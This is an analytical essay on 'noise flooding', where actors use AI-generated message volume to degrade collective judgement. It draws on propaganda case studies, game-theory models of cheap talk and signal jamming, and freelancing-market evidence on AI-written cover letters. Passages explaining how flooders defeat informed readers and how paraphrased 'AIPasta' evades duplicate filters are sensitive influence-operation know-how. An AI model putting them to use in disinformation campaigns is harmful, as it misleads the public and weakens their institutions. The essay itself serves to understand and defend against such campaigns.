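# Noise flooding: how AI-generated volume can disrupt collective judgement, and which defences hold

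## What is noise flooding, and who gains from it?

Noise flooding means sending large volumes of messages into a shared channel so that its readers learn less from it. The channel can be a social media feed, a newsroom's tip line, a search index or a government's public consultation. The flooder gains from the readers' confusion, delay or inaction, and may not care what they end up believing. Governments and companies did this long before generative AI, but they had to pay people to write the messages, which a language model can now write for almost nothing.

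Floods hinder collective sensemaking, the process by which a group collects, screens, checks and combines reports to judge what is true or what to do. For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around the 2024 elections there, including fact-checkers, journalists, officials, influencers and political consultants. Those who defend against propaganda had mostly expected deepfakes, convincing fake footage of candidates, but saw few. In Taiwan, they came to see deception as one part of a wider effort to distort how common a narrative looked online. The interviews record what these people noticed, but they don't measure how large the floods were or whether voters learned less because of them.

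### What it is not

Noise flooding is most similar to persuasion, but it can succeed even if readers believe none of the messages, whereas persuasion has to leave them with a particular belief. Many of the Indian creators whom Daepp and colleagues met used AI to praise a candidate or mock a rival, and made its use obvious to limit their legal and reputational risk. This is ordinary campaigning with new tools. Flooding and persuasion overlap when a flood is one-sided, meaning that all its messages push the same answer, because readers may treat the number of apparent supporters as evidence for that answer. A random flood does not persuade, because its messages carry no information and favour no answer.

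A flooder makes a message hard to find without removing it or punishing the person who sent it, as a censor would. Techdirt's *Censorship By Weaponizing Free Speech* argues that swamping people's attention serves the same purpose as the older methods, because it stops ideas from spreading. That seems right from the speaker's point of view, but the remedies differ. Publishing a banned report somewhere else gets around the ban, whereas posting more copies of a true report in a flooded channel also adds to what everyone has to read.

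Spammers want clicks or sales from the few people who respond, and they damage the channel as a by-product. Brookings' *Generative AI as a Weapon of War in Iran* lists the money to be made from viral posts among the reasons false claims filled the web at the start of the Israel-Hamas war in 2023. Someone who posts fake war footage for that money would switch to other content if it paid better.

Overload can also happen in good faith. *Slopaganda* (Klincewicz, Alfano and Ebrahimi Fard, 2025) notes that the phrase "attention economy" first described managers who had too many long reports from their own staff. Ten thousand sincere letters can be too many for an agency to read, just as ten thousand fake ones can. But the agency can learn most of what is in the sincere letters by reading a few hundred chosen at random, whereas a random sample from a flooded pile would be mostly fake letters.

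### The firehose and slopaganda

Two existing ideas partly describe noise flooding. The older comes from Paul and Matthews (2016), in *The Russian "Firehose of Falsehood" Propaganda Model*, a report for the research organisation RAND. They identified four features of Russian propaganda after 2008: high volume across many channels; rapid, continuous and repetitive delivery; no commitment to truth; and no commitment to consistency. Conventional advice on influence treats the last two as mistakes. A former paid commenter described 12-hour shifts with a quota of 135 comments of at least 200 characters each, or about one every five minutes. A language model can write that many comments in a few minutes.

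Paul and Matthews used experimental psychology to explain the firehose's apparent success. People find a claim more credible when they hear it from several sources, when many others endorse it, and when they have met it before. These findings are evidence that volume persuades, but they come from experiments on other material, and Paul and Matthews did not measure what the Russian campaign achieved. Only two of the benefits they list for high volume concern noise flooding itself: volume uses up the audience's attention, and it can bury a competing message under disagreement.

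The newer idea is slopaganda. Klincewicz and colleagues combined "slop", unwanted AI-generated content, with "propaganda" to describe slop that someone spreads to manipulate beliefs for political ends. Oxford University Press made it word of the year in December 2026. Heaton (2026) reports in *Slopaganda is the Oxford Word of the Year 2026* that its relative frequency rose 1,300% in a year. The original definition excludes one-off fakes. When Donald Trump posted AI images in 2024 suggesting that Taylor Swift had endorsed him, the effect depended on the size of his audience, not the number of images.

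Noise flooding is broader than slopaganda in some ways, since it need not be political, involve AI or aim to influence anyone's beliefs. It is also narrower, because much of what worries Klincewicz and colleagues is tailoring, which means matching messages to one reader's fears and prior opinions so that the reader remembers them. Their account also includes Steve Bannon, a former executive chairman of Breitbart News, boasting that his strategy was to "flood the zone with shit", which is closer to noise flooding than most of their other examples.

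### Four steps, and what volume does at each

People first collect reports by scrolling, searching and opening their post, and AI assistants now run many of the searches and fetch the pages. Flooding at this stage lowers the honest share, the fraction of messages or participants in the channel that are sincere. The damage is worst in a data void, a topic with so little reliable material that a search returns whatever someone has planted there. Wars and disasters can create data voids that last a few hours or days. In an April 2026 Asia Times article about the war between the United States and Iran, Alfano and Klincewicz noted that misleading AI material can appear quickly in an emergency, just when people want information and authoritative sources are scarce.

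Screening is a quick, error-prone first look that decides which items get a careful check. Software has done most of it for years, through spam filters, duplicate detectors and ranking systems, with human moderators handling disputed cases. Language models increasingly do it too. A filter that wrongly passes 2% of fake items lets through 20 when there are 1,000 of them and 2,000 when there are 100,000, while the number of honest items stays the same. AI also makes fake items harder to filter. *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (2026) points out that a model can write many versions of one message with the same meaning but different wording, which weakens any detector that looks for exact copies. Researchers call the result "AIPasta", and the people Daepp and colleagues interviewed described its use.

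Checking is the slow part, because it can mean ringing a witness, working out where a video was shot, or reading the study that a comment cites. Journalists, fact-checkers and officials still do most of it where the stakes are high, though AI agents can take over pieces such as tracing a quotation to its source. The verification budget, the number of items that they can check carefully in a given period, does not grow when a flood arrives. Brandolini's law, a popular rule of thumb, holds that refuting nonsense takes ten times the energy of producing it. The rule began as a joke on Twitter and the factor of ten is not based on measurement, but AI has surely pushed the ratio up, since it has reduced the effort of producing nonsense far more than the effort of phoning a witness. Ferrara (2026), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, adds that many institutions rely on a person being able to review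 the important items. In a flood, somebody has to find those items first, so the burden falls back on screening.

At the combining step, a person, a formula or a model turns many reports into one judgement. Examples include editors, vote counts, averages and the AI summaries that now appear above many search results. Some government bodies also use language models to sort consultation responses into themes. Volume matters here whenever the method treats repetition as confirmation. *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation* warns that coordinated contamination changes "what later appears to be a plausible synthesis". A summary can report its inputs accurately and still be wrong if, for example, five hundred of them came from one sender. Readers who suspect this may become too distrustful. Christopher Paul, in RAND's *Beyond the Headlines* (2016), said that "a falling tide sinks all boats", meaning that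 once most sources deserve distrust, people discount the few good ones as well. Ferrara calls the two failures, trusting too much and trusting too little, credulity and cynicism. Paul and Ferrara based these predictions about readers on reasoning, and neither tested them.

The information-warfare researcher Carlo Kopp, in *Considerations on Deception Techniques Used in Political and Product Marketing*, described two ways in which saturation defeats a reader. He borrowed Claude Shannon's formula for the capacity of a noisy channel,

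$$C = W \log_2\left(1 + \frac{P}{N}\right)$$

where $W$ is the bandwidth, $P$ the power of the signal and $N$ the power of the noise. A reader who cannot tell real messages from filler faces an $N$ far larger than $P$, and the capacity $C$ falls towards zero. A reader who can tell them apart, but has an afternoon for a month's worth of paper, has too small a $W$. This is an analogy more than a model, since Kopp leaves open how one would measure the "power" of a message. It is a useful analogy all the same, because a better filter helps the reader who cannot tell the messages apart and does little for the one who has simply run out of time.

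### What the flooder is paid for

To model a flooder one has to say what it wants, and flooders want different things. The table sets out five payoffs.

| Goal | The flooder gains when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Move readers to one answer | the group picks that answer, true or not | a company with a product under review |
| Maximise error | the group settles on anything but the truth | a state under accusation |
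| Delay a decision | another month passes without one | an industry that faces regulation |
| Bury one true message | readers never find or absorb that message | a department defending a purchase |
| Prevent coordination | too few people act together | a government facing protest |

Some people flood a consultation to get a particular outcome, which is the payoff closest to persuasion. A vape seller, for example, might send ten thousand responses under invented names to a consultation such as the UK's on vaping. This would work only if the agency counted the responses.

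A stranger goal is to lead people into error. After a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, Russian sources blamed a Ukrainian fighter jet, Ukrainian ground forces who were aiming at Vladimir Putin's plane, and Ukrainian air traffic controllers. RAND's *Russian Propaganda Is Pervasive, and America Is Behind the Power Curve* (2016) compares these stories with the Dutch investigators' finding that the weapon was a Buk, a Russian anti-aircraft missile system of a kind that Russian-backed rebels had boasted of acquiring weeks before. The stories did not have to fit together, because any answer other than the Buk suited Moscow. A flooder with this goal does need to know the truth, or think it does, to steer people away from it.

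Messages can be much less convincing when the aim is delay. Cigarette makers profited for decades from research and publicity that kept the link between smoking and cancer looking unsettled. Where the law requires an agency to consider every response, a flood can delay a decision even if officials recognise all of it as junk, because they still have to go through it.

Kopp's example of burial is the evidence that Australia's Department of Defence gave to a parliamentary committee in the early 2000s, when it wanted to retire its F-111 strike aircraft early and buy the Joint Strike Fighter. He found long, superficial passages on the virtues of the new plane and the failings of the old one, full of jargon that legislators would have to look up. He argued that the length hid awkward facts from them, such as the risks in the new programme. Kopp was a public critic of the purchase, and he inferred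 the intent from the text, although officials also write long, dull evidence for innocent reasons. His example illustrates how burial could work, but it is weaker evidence that anyone planned it.

A government can use noise flooding to prevent a protest without changing anyone's opinion of the government. People join a demonstration partly because they expect others to come, so the government only needs to hide how many would come, or bury the posts that give the time and place. The Chinese government's mass posting on social media at tense moments is consistent with this aim.

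### Why volume is a poor guide to motive

One campaign can bring several of these benefits at once. The stories about Flight 17 steered some readers towards a wrong answer and gave others a reason to wait for more facts. They also served as a test, since according to RAND, Russian propagandists put out inconsistent claims to see which ones would catch on with which audience. A sender can therefore start by spreading confusion and switch to persuasion once a story catches on.

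The same flood can therefore come from senders with quite different aims. Suppose thousands of suspicious messages favour option A. The sender may want A to win, may know that B is right and want the group to choose wrongly, or may want the group to notice the fakes and spend six months investigating them. If the messages are split evenly between A and B, they might come from one flooder who wants confusion or from two rivals who each want to win. An observer can learn a little more from what the sender does after being exposed. Paul and Matthews observed that Russian outlets dropped a story once it failed and moved on to another, whereas someone who cared about that story would have defended it. But this is weak evidence of the sender's aim, because a persuader looking for a story that works would also drop those that fail.

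A large volume of AI-generated content doesn't show that its producers are hostile. According to The Guardian, News Corp Australia was publishing 3,000 AI-generated "local" stories a week, presumably because they brought in readers cheaply. During the Iran war of 2026, social media feeds carried a mixture of material that no outsider could sort by motive. Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* describes a surge of fake drone footage and fabricated satellite images, with official accounts openly sharing false material. Iranian creators made viral cartoons of Donald Trump and Satan as Lego figures, and said they were fighting "a battle between truth and falsehood". Alfano and Klincewicz see several effects in such videos at once, including a lasting emotional association and a general doubt about everything else online.

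### Some vocabulary and a running example

In game theory, cheap talk is a message that the sender gives up nothing to send and the receiver cannot verify. An answer typed into an anonymous web form is an example, but it can still be informative if the sender and the reader want roughly the same thing.

A costly signal is a message that readers believe because sending it would take more money or effort than an insincere sender would spend. Ferrara observes that many institutions relied on such signals without thinking about it, since a plausible document or a familiar voice was hard to fake and was therefore some evidence that it was genuine.

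Signal jamming means distorting what others observe so that they learn less from it. Radio jamming is the literal case. In economics, the textbook example is an established firm that secretly cuts its prices while a newcomer tests the market, so that the newcomer cannot tell whether its product would sell.

In a Sybil attack, one actor poses as many participants. The term comes from computer networks, where a single machine can register thousands of identities and cast a vote with each.

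Suppose an agency asks the public which of two options, A or B, is better, and there is a right answer. It hears from 1,000 honest respondents, each with a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. Real respondents read the same newspapers and make the same mistakes, so assuming independence overstates how reliable the count is. Without a flood, the count comes out near 600 to 400, and chance typically moves the larger number by only about 15. A simple majority therefore almost never picks the wrong option, even though each respondent alone is not much more accurate than a coin flip.

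A flooder can cut the honest share of responses to 20% by adding 4,000 of its own, or to 10% by adding 9,000. The added responses may all name the same option or split at random. The agency may or may not know that a flood is under way, and it may be able to check a few hundred respondents or none. It is free to count, weight, sample or discard responses, but it has to choose without knowing which of the five payoffs the flooder is after.

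## When do messages stop carrying information?

A message carries information if it gives a reader who understands how senders behave reason to change their mind. This depends on what the senders want and how much effort or money writing takes. The simplest case has one sender, one reader and messages that take no effort or money to send.

### Cheap talk between people who partly agree

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled an expert who advises a decision-maker but wants a slightly different decision. Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra (2024) give the textbook version in *Bayesian Bullshit*. The state of the world, such as the right size for a budget, is a number $\theta$ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The expert sees $\theta$ and sends any message she likes. The decision-maker then picks an action $a$ and loses $(a-\theta)^2$, while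 the expert loses $(a-\theta-b)^2$, whatever message she sends. The expert's ideal action is therefore higher than the decision-maker's by a fixed bias $b$, which both of them know.

Exact reports cannot last in this game. If the reader believed every number, the expert would add $b$ to the truth. If the reader expected this and subtracted $b$, the expert would add more.

A vague report can last. Take $b = 0.1$, and suppose the expert says "low" when $\theta$ is under 0.3 and "high" otherwise. The reader responds to each word with the middle of its range, 0.15 or 0.65. An expert who sees exactly 0.3 would like an action of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so she is indifferent. Below that point she prefers the response to "low", and above it the response to "high". She would still like to nudge the reader up by 0.1, but the only lie open to her moves the reader by 0.5, which is too far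 whenever $\theta$ is below 0.3. In general the cut-off is

$$t = \tfrac{1}{2} - 2b$$

Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium has this form, in which the expert in effect reports only which interval $\theta$ lies in. With $b = 0.1$, having two words reduces the reader's average squared error to 0.031, from 0.083 with no advice. When the bias is 0.05, there can be three intervals. When it reaches 0.25, the cut-off falls to zero and the expert's messages carry no information.

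Hernández and von Stengel (2014), in *Nash Codes for Noisy Channels*, note that every game of this kind also has a babbling equilibrium, in which nobody learns anything. If the reader ignores the messages, the expert may as well send them at random, and if she sends them at random, the reader is right to ignore them, so neither can do better by changing course alone. This equilibrium exists even when their interests match perfectly, so a channel that people learned to ignore during a flood could stay useless after the flood ends.

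### What one message is worth in a flood

The biased expert's messages at least depend on the truth, whereas the messages in a random flood do not. Suppose a reader wants to know whether A or B is right and sees one message. Honest senders are right 90% of the time and make up a fraction $h$ of all senders. The rest flip a coin, and the reader cannot tell who is who. If A is right, the message names A with probability $0.9h + 0.5(1-h)$. If B is right, it names A with probability $0.1h + 0.5(1-h)$. The likelihood ratio, which is the factor by which the message should multiply the reader's odds on A, is therefore

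$$\frac{0.5 + 0.4h}{0.5 - 0.4h}$$

| Honest share | Likelihood ratio | Confidence of a reader who began at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 90% |
| 80% | 4.6 | 82% |
| 50% | 2.3 | 70% |
| 20% | 1.4 | 58% |
| 10% | 1.17 | 54% |

A reader who acts only at 70% confidence will stop acting once the honest share drops below half. A flooder who wants delay can therefore get it without fooling the reader, who is right that the message is too weak to act on.

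The tipping point of one half depends on the numbers chosen. If honest senders are right only 60% of the time, like the respondents to the agency's consultation on A and B, a single message never brings a reader to 70% confidence, even without a flood.

More messages can make up for weaker ones. If senders err independently, their likelihood ratios multiply, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many more messages support one answer than the other. If half the senders are honest, answer A needs a lead of about three messages to be as strongly supported as it would be by one message from a sender known to be honest. If a tenth are honest, it needs a lead of about 14. Readers can therefore still get the same information after a random flood, but they have to read many more messages. They also need a reasonable estimate of $h$, so a flooder can do further damage by keeping them uncertain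 about it.

### When honest senders give up

So far we have assumed that honest senders keep writing no matter what the flooder does. But someone who writes only to influence a reader has no reason to spend even five minutes on a message if they know the reader will no longer act on any single message. When such people stop writing, the honest share of messages falls further.

The decline can be gradual if readers respond by degrees. Suppose 1,000 people could each send an honest message, which would move the reader's confidence by $40h$ percentage points. Each person writes only if this effect meets their minimum, and the minimums are spread evenly between 0 and 32 points. With no flood, a message moves the reader by 40 points, so all 1,000 people write.

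If a flooder adds 250 random messages, the honest share is 80%, a message still moves the reader by 32 points, and no honest writer leaves. With 1,000 random messages, the honest share starts at 50% and a message moves the reader by 20 points, which is enough to keep only 625 of the 1,000 honest writers. When the others leave, the honest share falls to 38%, so more writers leave, until 250 remain among 1,250 messages. Between 250 and 1,250 random messages, each additional one drives out exactly one honest writer. At 1,250 no honest writers remain, and the channel reaches the babbling equilibrium.

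The figures are invented, and real people would take longer to stop writing. Many write out of duty or anger, or because it is their job, and would continue even if nobody read their messages. AI also makes writing easier for honest people, although it saves them less of the work of finding something out. The example still suggests that counting fake messages understates the harm of a flood, because some of the harm comes from honest people no longer sending messages.

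### Can noise ever help?

*Noisy Talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) adds noise to Crawford and Sobel's game. With some probability, the reader receives a random message instead of the expert's and cannot tell that this has happened. Surprisingly, a small enough amount of noise improves communication for almost every level of bias.

They trace the idea to an example by the game theorist Roger Myerson, in which the expert sends a carrier pigeon in state A but not in state B, and the bird gets lost half the time. If the bird always arrived, its absence would reveal state B, and the reader would take the action she likes least. She would therefore send it in both states, and its arrival would carry no information. Because the bird is unreliable, the reader can't tell whether a missing bird was lost or never sent. The reader then chooses a compromise that suits her well enough in state B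 that she has no reason to send the bird.

Noise helps a biased expert who would otherwise hide what she knows. A sincere respondent to a consultation has nothing to hide, so random messages only dilute what she sends. Noise also helps only in the right amount, and a flooder has no reason to stop at that amount.

Srivastava and colleagues examined senders who know nothing. Their title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who held that bullshitters, who do not care what is true, are greater enemies of truth than liars. In their model, the reader faces an informed expert with probability $p$, and otherwise an ignorant sender who wants the reader's action to be as high or as low as possible.

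An ignorant sender who wants the reader to take a high action always says "high". The reader therefore discounts that word, and the informed expert changes when she uses it. Both the expert and the reader end up worse off, which fits Frankfurt's view of bullshit.

If an ignorant sender wants low actions and always says "low", the result can go the other way. The reader responds to "low" with a higher action because the sender may know nothing. This makes "low" more acceptable to an expert who wants higher actions than the reader does, so she says it more often. With a bias of 0.2 and one ignorant sender in ten, the formula in *Bayesian Bullshit* gives a cut-off of 0.23 instead of 0.10. This divides the range more evenly, and the reader's average squared error falls from 0.061 to 0.054. But if half of all senders are ignorant, the error rises to 0.069. In a flood, the ignorant share is usually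 far more than half, so this benefit has little bearing on floods.

The model is more useful for understanding one-sided floods. If the ignorant senders always say "low", the word "high" still comes only from people who know something. Similarly, if half of all senders are flooders who always name A, a message for A has a likelihood ratio of only 1.7, while a message for B keeps its full ratio of 9. A reader who knows which side the flood is on can therefore learn a lot from the few messages for the other side. The flooder can spoil this by also sending some messages for B.

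### Why a costly message is easier to believe

A message is hard to trust when anyone can send it with little effort. Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market showed how effort can make a message credible. In the model, employers cannot see ability, but able people find education easier. If a degree raises pay enough to justify the effort for able people but not for others, only able people get one. Employers can then treat a degree as evidence of ability, even if the course taught nothing.

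Cover letters can work in the same way. Suppose the chance of a job is worth an hour's work to any applicant. A tailored letter takes a suitable applicant 20 minutes, but takes an unsuitable one two hours because he first has to learn what the job involves, so only the suitable applicant writes one. If a tool saved each of them 20 minutes, the letter would be just as informative, because the unsuitable applicant would still need more than an hour. But a tool that writes the letter for either of them in ten seconds removes the difference in time that made it informative. Both applicants can then send one, and the employer can't use the letters to tell them apart, however good the letters are.

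Raising the cost of a message helps keep it informative only up to a point. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) models rival groups that can pay to reassure each other before a possible conflict. Hostile groups imitate reassurance if it costs too little, but if it costs too much, nobody offers it and peaceful groups cannot show that they are peaceful.

A penalty can also apply only to lies. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds one to Crawford and Sobel's game. The penalty grows with the gap between the expert's claim and the truth, and is multiplied by a factor $k$. At $k = 0$ the game is ordinary cheap talk, and as $k$ becomes very large the expert comes close to telling the truth. In between, she almost always exaggerates. The reader expects this and discounts her claims, so an expert who told the truth would look worse than she is. At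 the lower end of the scale, the reader can still work out the truth exactly. Near the top, there is no room left to exaggerate, so experts with different information make the same claims and the reader cannot tell them apart.

Kartik names three deterrents to lying: penalties for liars who get caught, the work of faking evidence, and people's dislike of lying. AI removes much of the work of faking evidence. It also lets one person send thousands of lies without composing any of them, which probably weakens the dislike. Penalties can still deter liars, but only where somebody can find the sender.

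### What happened to the cover letter

Hiring offers the best evidence so far on what happens when writing takes almost no effort. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and freelancers each bid a price and attach a short letter. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, with 2.7 million applications. They used a language model to score about 1.6 million of the letters from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely each addressed the particular job.

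Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a letter one standard deviation better than another improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the bid by $25.67. By the spring of 2024, the same improvement was worth only $14.85. The earlier letters were informative because they took effort, even though the average worker spent only a minute and a half reading the post and replying. Workers who took longer wrote better letters and were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

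In April 2023 the website added a button that writes the letter for the worker. Letters written with this tool scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for letters before ChatGPT, and those on which workers had spent less time scored higher. Scores also varied more than before, so employers could still see differences between letters, but by 2024 the score no longer predicted who would do the job well.

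The average number of applications per job also rose, from 28.9 before ChatGPT to 62.7 afterwards. Galdin and Silbert estimate that employers seriously considered about 12 applications per job before ChatGPT and about 17 afterwards. They do not show how much of the increase in applications was due to AI.

Galdin and Silbert modelled the earlier market and simulated it without letters to see how losing the signal affects hiring. Employers in the simulation hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5%, which roughly made up for the weaker hires, so employers lost almost nothing and workers bore the loss. These figures describe a market in which letters carry no information, a more complete loss than the data show for 2024.

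Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the button itself in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, using 5.8 million bids from the same website between January and September 2023. Only workers on the more expensive membership plans could use it. After workers gained access, their letters matched the wording of the job post more closely, compared with those of workers without access. The match improved most for workers who had written the most generic letters before.

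The link between a well-matched letter and a reply from the employer then fell by 52% across the market, although workers had used the tool for only about one letter in six. It fell by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for the others. Employers could not see who had used the tool, so they trusted every letter less, just as readers flooded with fake messages also discount honest ones. Part of the fall may have another cause, because the figures come from comparing the market before and after the launch. GPT-4 had come out five weeks before the launch, and some of the letters written without the tool surely came from ChatGPT.

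Employers relied more on a signal that was harder to fake, giving a worker's reputation score 22% more weight when deciding whom to contact. Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or in how many jobs employers filled and workers completed. This result is compatible with Galdin and Silbert's simulation, though it seems more reassuring. A market can fill just as many jobs with less able people, and the simulation predicted only a 1.5% drop in hiring. Galdin and Silbert also estimated that reputation and other visible traits explain only about 3% of the variation in ability, so they are a poor substitute for informative messages. Relying on reputation also favours established workers over newcomers.

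Other experiments found smaller effects in the same direction. Columbia Business School reports that when Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright let job candidates and entrepreneurs use AI, evaluators became 4–9% worse at telling the skilled from the less qualified. In two field experiments, *Labor market signals* (2026) found that language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interviews. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that recruiters gave little weight. Once recruiters knew that applicants were using AI, they valued good human-written letters more, though this helps only if they can identify such letters.

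None of these applicants were trying to confuse anybody, so the studies measure the effects of low-effort writing without deliberate flooding. Freelancer.com also has defences that an anonymous web form lacks. It has records of its users' work histories, and in 2023 it limited free members to six bids a month, which Cui and colleagues think may have held volume down.

### Does a higher cost of lying always help?

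Vaccari (2021), in *Influential News and Policy-making*, built a model in which a higher penalty for lying leads to more lying. Several governments have passed laws against fake news on the assumption that penalties would reduce it.

Two candidates compete for a voter's support. The incumbent commits to a policy, and then the challenger does. A media outlet knows which candidate is more competent and publishes a report. If it lies, it incurs a penalty that grows with the size of the lie. The outlet and the voter both want a competent winner, but they prefer different policies.

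When lying is easy, the outlet can easily swing the election, so both candidates adopt its favourite policy. The outlet then has no reason to lie and reports their competence truthfully, so the voter has perfect information but gets the worst possible policies. If lying becomes hard enough, the candidates start to offer different policies, which gives the outlet a reason to lie for the one it prefers. The voter reads more false reports and makes more mistakes, but is better off because the policies have improved.

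This shows that raising the cost of lying does not always reduce lying. In Vaccari's model, though, an increase never hurts the voter. A small increase may achieve nothing, because the candidates keep trying to win over the outlet until the cost is high enough. Any money spent on enforcing the increase is then wasted. An incumbent who can set the cost will choose a low one, which is the worst outcome for the voter.

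The result depends on a single influential outlet that politicians want to please, so it may not apply to a flooder with ten thousand invented names. The warning about measurement still applies, because the number of false messages can rise while people's decisions get better.

Better detection can also help deceivers. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) adds an imperfect lie detector to a cheap-talk game. A more accurate detector helped readers, but in some of the calculated cases it also helped deceptive senders. One plausible reason is that people who trust a detector are easier to fool when it misses a lie.

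Laws and detectors of this kind at least target false messages, whereas a fee for each message also applies to true ones and may drive out honest people before it stops a flooder with a large budget.

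## How can a flooder confuse people who know what it is doing?

Readers who know how a sender distorts its messages should be able to correct for the distortion. In *Noise, fake news, and tenacious Bayesians*, Brody (2021) treats disinformation as noise biased in one direction and argues that it affects only people unaware of it. In his example, the truth is either 0 or 1, and a reader sees that value with added noise that has a standard deviation of 0.2. A reading of 0.73 implies a 0.3% chance that the truth is 0. If someone secretly lowers the reading by 0.093, the reader puts that chance at 3.2%. A reader who knew about the shift would add 0.093 back and get the right figure.

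Flooders carry on even where most people know about them, which would make little sense if awareness were enough to defeat them. The economic theory of signal jamming began with cases where awareness is enough, and later work found the conditions under which flooding can still work.

### When readers can undo the distortion

In Bengt Holmström's model of managers' careers, employers judge a manager's ability from output, which is the sum of ability, effort and luck. They can't see effort, so the manager works harder to look more able. Suppose employers expect 3 units of effort and see an output of 10. They credit the manager with 7 units of ability and luck, which is correct if he did put in 3. He hasn't fooled them, but he still has to make the effort, because without it he would produce 7 and they would credit him with only 4.

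Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole's 1986 model of an established firm's secret price cuts has the same outcome. The newcomer to the market expects the cut and allows for it. The firm still has to cut its prices, because otherwise the newcomer would allow for a cut that never happened and think the market more profitable than it is.

Kyriazis and Lou (2025), in *(In)Effectiveness of Signal Jamming in Regime-Change Games*, explain why the correction works. The manager doesn't know his own ability, and the firm doesn't know how well the newcomer's product would sell, so neither can vary the distortion with the truth. Readers can work out the distortion and subtract it. Even a sender who knows the truth may fail to hide it if readers see the report exactly and each truth leads to a different report, because readers can then work backwards from the report to the truth.

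Readers who know what a flooder is doing can correct for it, unless different truths lead to the same report. Suppose an agency is consulting on options A and B and knows that a flooder always adds 4,000 responses for A. It can subtract them and recover the honest count, which is about 600 to 400 for the right answer. But a flooder who knows the right answer could instead add just 200 responses for the wrong one. The count would then be about 600 each, whether A or B is right, so the agency would learn almost nothing from it even if it knew exactly what the flooder was doing.

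Noise can also prevent the correction, even when each truth leads to a different report. *Strategic Gaussian Signaling under Linear Sensitivity Mismatch* (2026) makes this point about a noisy channel, where the receiver knows the sender's rule but sees only a blurred version of each report. A sender can exploit the blur by making the reports for different truths more alike.

### A politician who gains from confusion

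Edmond and Lu (2021), in *Creating confusion*, modelled a sender of this kind. A politician knows the state of the world, and many citizens each receive a noisy signal of it. The citizens want to act in a way that suits that state, and the politician wants to stop them. He can spend resources to distort their signals, but he can't credibly promise not to. The citizens are rational and understand his incentives. He gains from their errors in either direction, so he resembles the flooder whose goal is to maximise error.

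The model in *Creating confusion* uses squared losses and normal distributions, and has exactly one equilibrium in which citizens' actions are a linear function of what they see. In that equilibrium, citizens' beliefs are on average neither too high nor too low, but they are noisier than they would be without the politician.

A stripped-down version, simpler than Edmond and Lu's model, shows how this happens. The truth $\theta$ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The politician sees $\theta$ and chooses a report $y$. Each citizen sees $x = y + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is that citizen's own random error, also with variance 1, and then takes the action $kx$. The politician's payoff is the citizens' average squared error minus the cost of the distortion,

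$$E\left[(kx-\theta)^2\right] - c\,(y-\theta)^2$$

where $c$ sets how expensive it is to distort. For a given $k$, and as long as $c$ is greater than $k^2$, his best report is $y = b\theta$, with

$$b = \frac{c-k}{c-k^2}$$

The citizens' best response to that rule is $k = b/(1+b^2)$, which leaves them with an average squared error of $1/(1+b^2)$. In equilibrium both equations hold.

Without manipulation, $b$ is 1 and the error is 0.50. When $c$ is 1, $b$ falls to 0.68 and the error rises to 0.68. When $c$ is 0.3, $b$ falls to 0.25 and the error rises to 0.94. Citizens who saw no signals and always guessed the average would have an error of 1, so when $c$ is 0.3, the politician has made the citizens' signals almost useless.

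The politician confuses citizens by making extreme truths look ordinary. Suppose the truth is 2. Without manipulation, citizens see 2 on average and act on 1, because they know an unusual reading may be partly luck. When $c$ is 0.3, the politician reports about 0.5, and citizens act on about 0.12. Exaggerating would not help him here, because citizens already act on less than they see, so a small exaggeration would bring them closer to the truth.

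The citizens know that the report is about a quarter of the truth, so they could multiply what they see by four. But this would also multiply their random errors by four, raising the variance of the errors from 1 to 16, just as turning up a faint recording also makes the hiss louder. In Brody's example, by contrast, the reader could add back the missing 0.093 without increasing the noise.

A random flood works similarly if readers judge by the average message. When only a fifth of the messages are honest, a change in the truth moves the average only a fifth as much as it would without the flood. Readers who know the honest share can scale the average back up, but this also magnifies the random variation in their sample. Unlike Edmond and Lu's politician, the flooder doesn't need to know the truth.

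In *Social Media and Democracy* (2022), someone who designs an extra signal for voters can change an election even if the signal is unbiased, as long as the voters' own information is weak enough.

### What happens when distortion gets cheaper

Edmond and Lu applied their model to social media, which they assumed gave citizens more precise information but also made manipulation easier. They found that if manipulation becomes easy enough, citizens end up worse off despite starting with better information.

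The stripped-down version has a threshold too. The table gives the citizens' average squared error at two levels of random error.

| Cost of distortion, $c$ | Error when noise variance is 1 | Error when noise variance is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No manipulation | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.61 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| 0.3 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Suppose that $c$ is 3 and the noise variance is 1 before social media arrives, so the error is 0.55. Social media then cuts the noise variance to 0.1. If $c$ falls only to 1.5, the error drops to 0.10 and citizens are much better off. If $c$ falls to 0.5, the error rises to 0.98. As the noise shrinks towards zero, the dividing line in this version approaches $c = 1$, so citizens learn nearly everything if $c$ is above 1 and nearly nothing if it is below.

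In the two bottom rows, citizens with more precise information make larger errors even though the cost of distortion is the same. They rely on their information more, so the politician gains more from distorting it. Edmond reached a related conclusion in *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change*. A government that uses propaganda to look hard to overthrow is more likely to survive if citizens have enough information.

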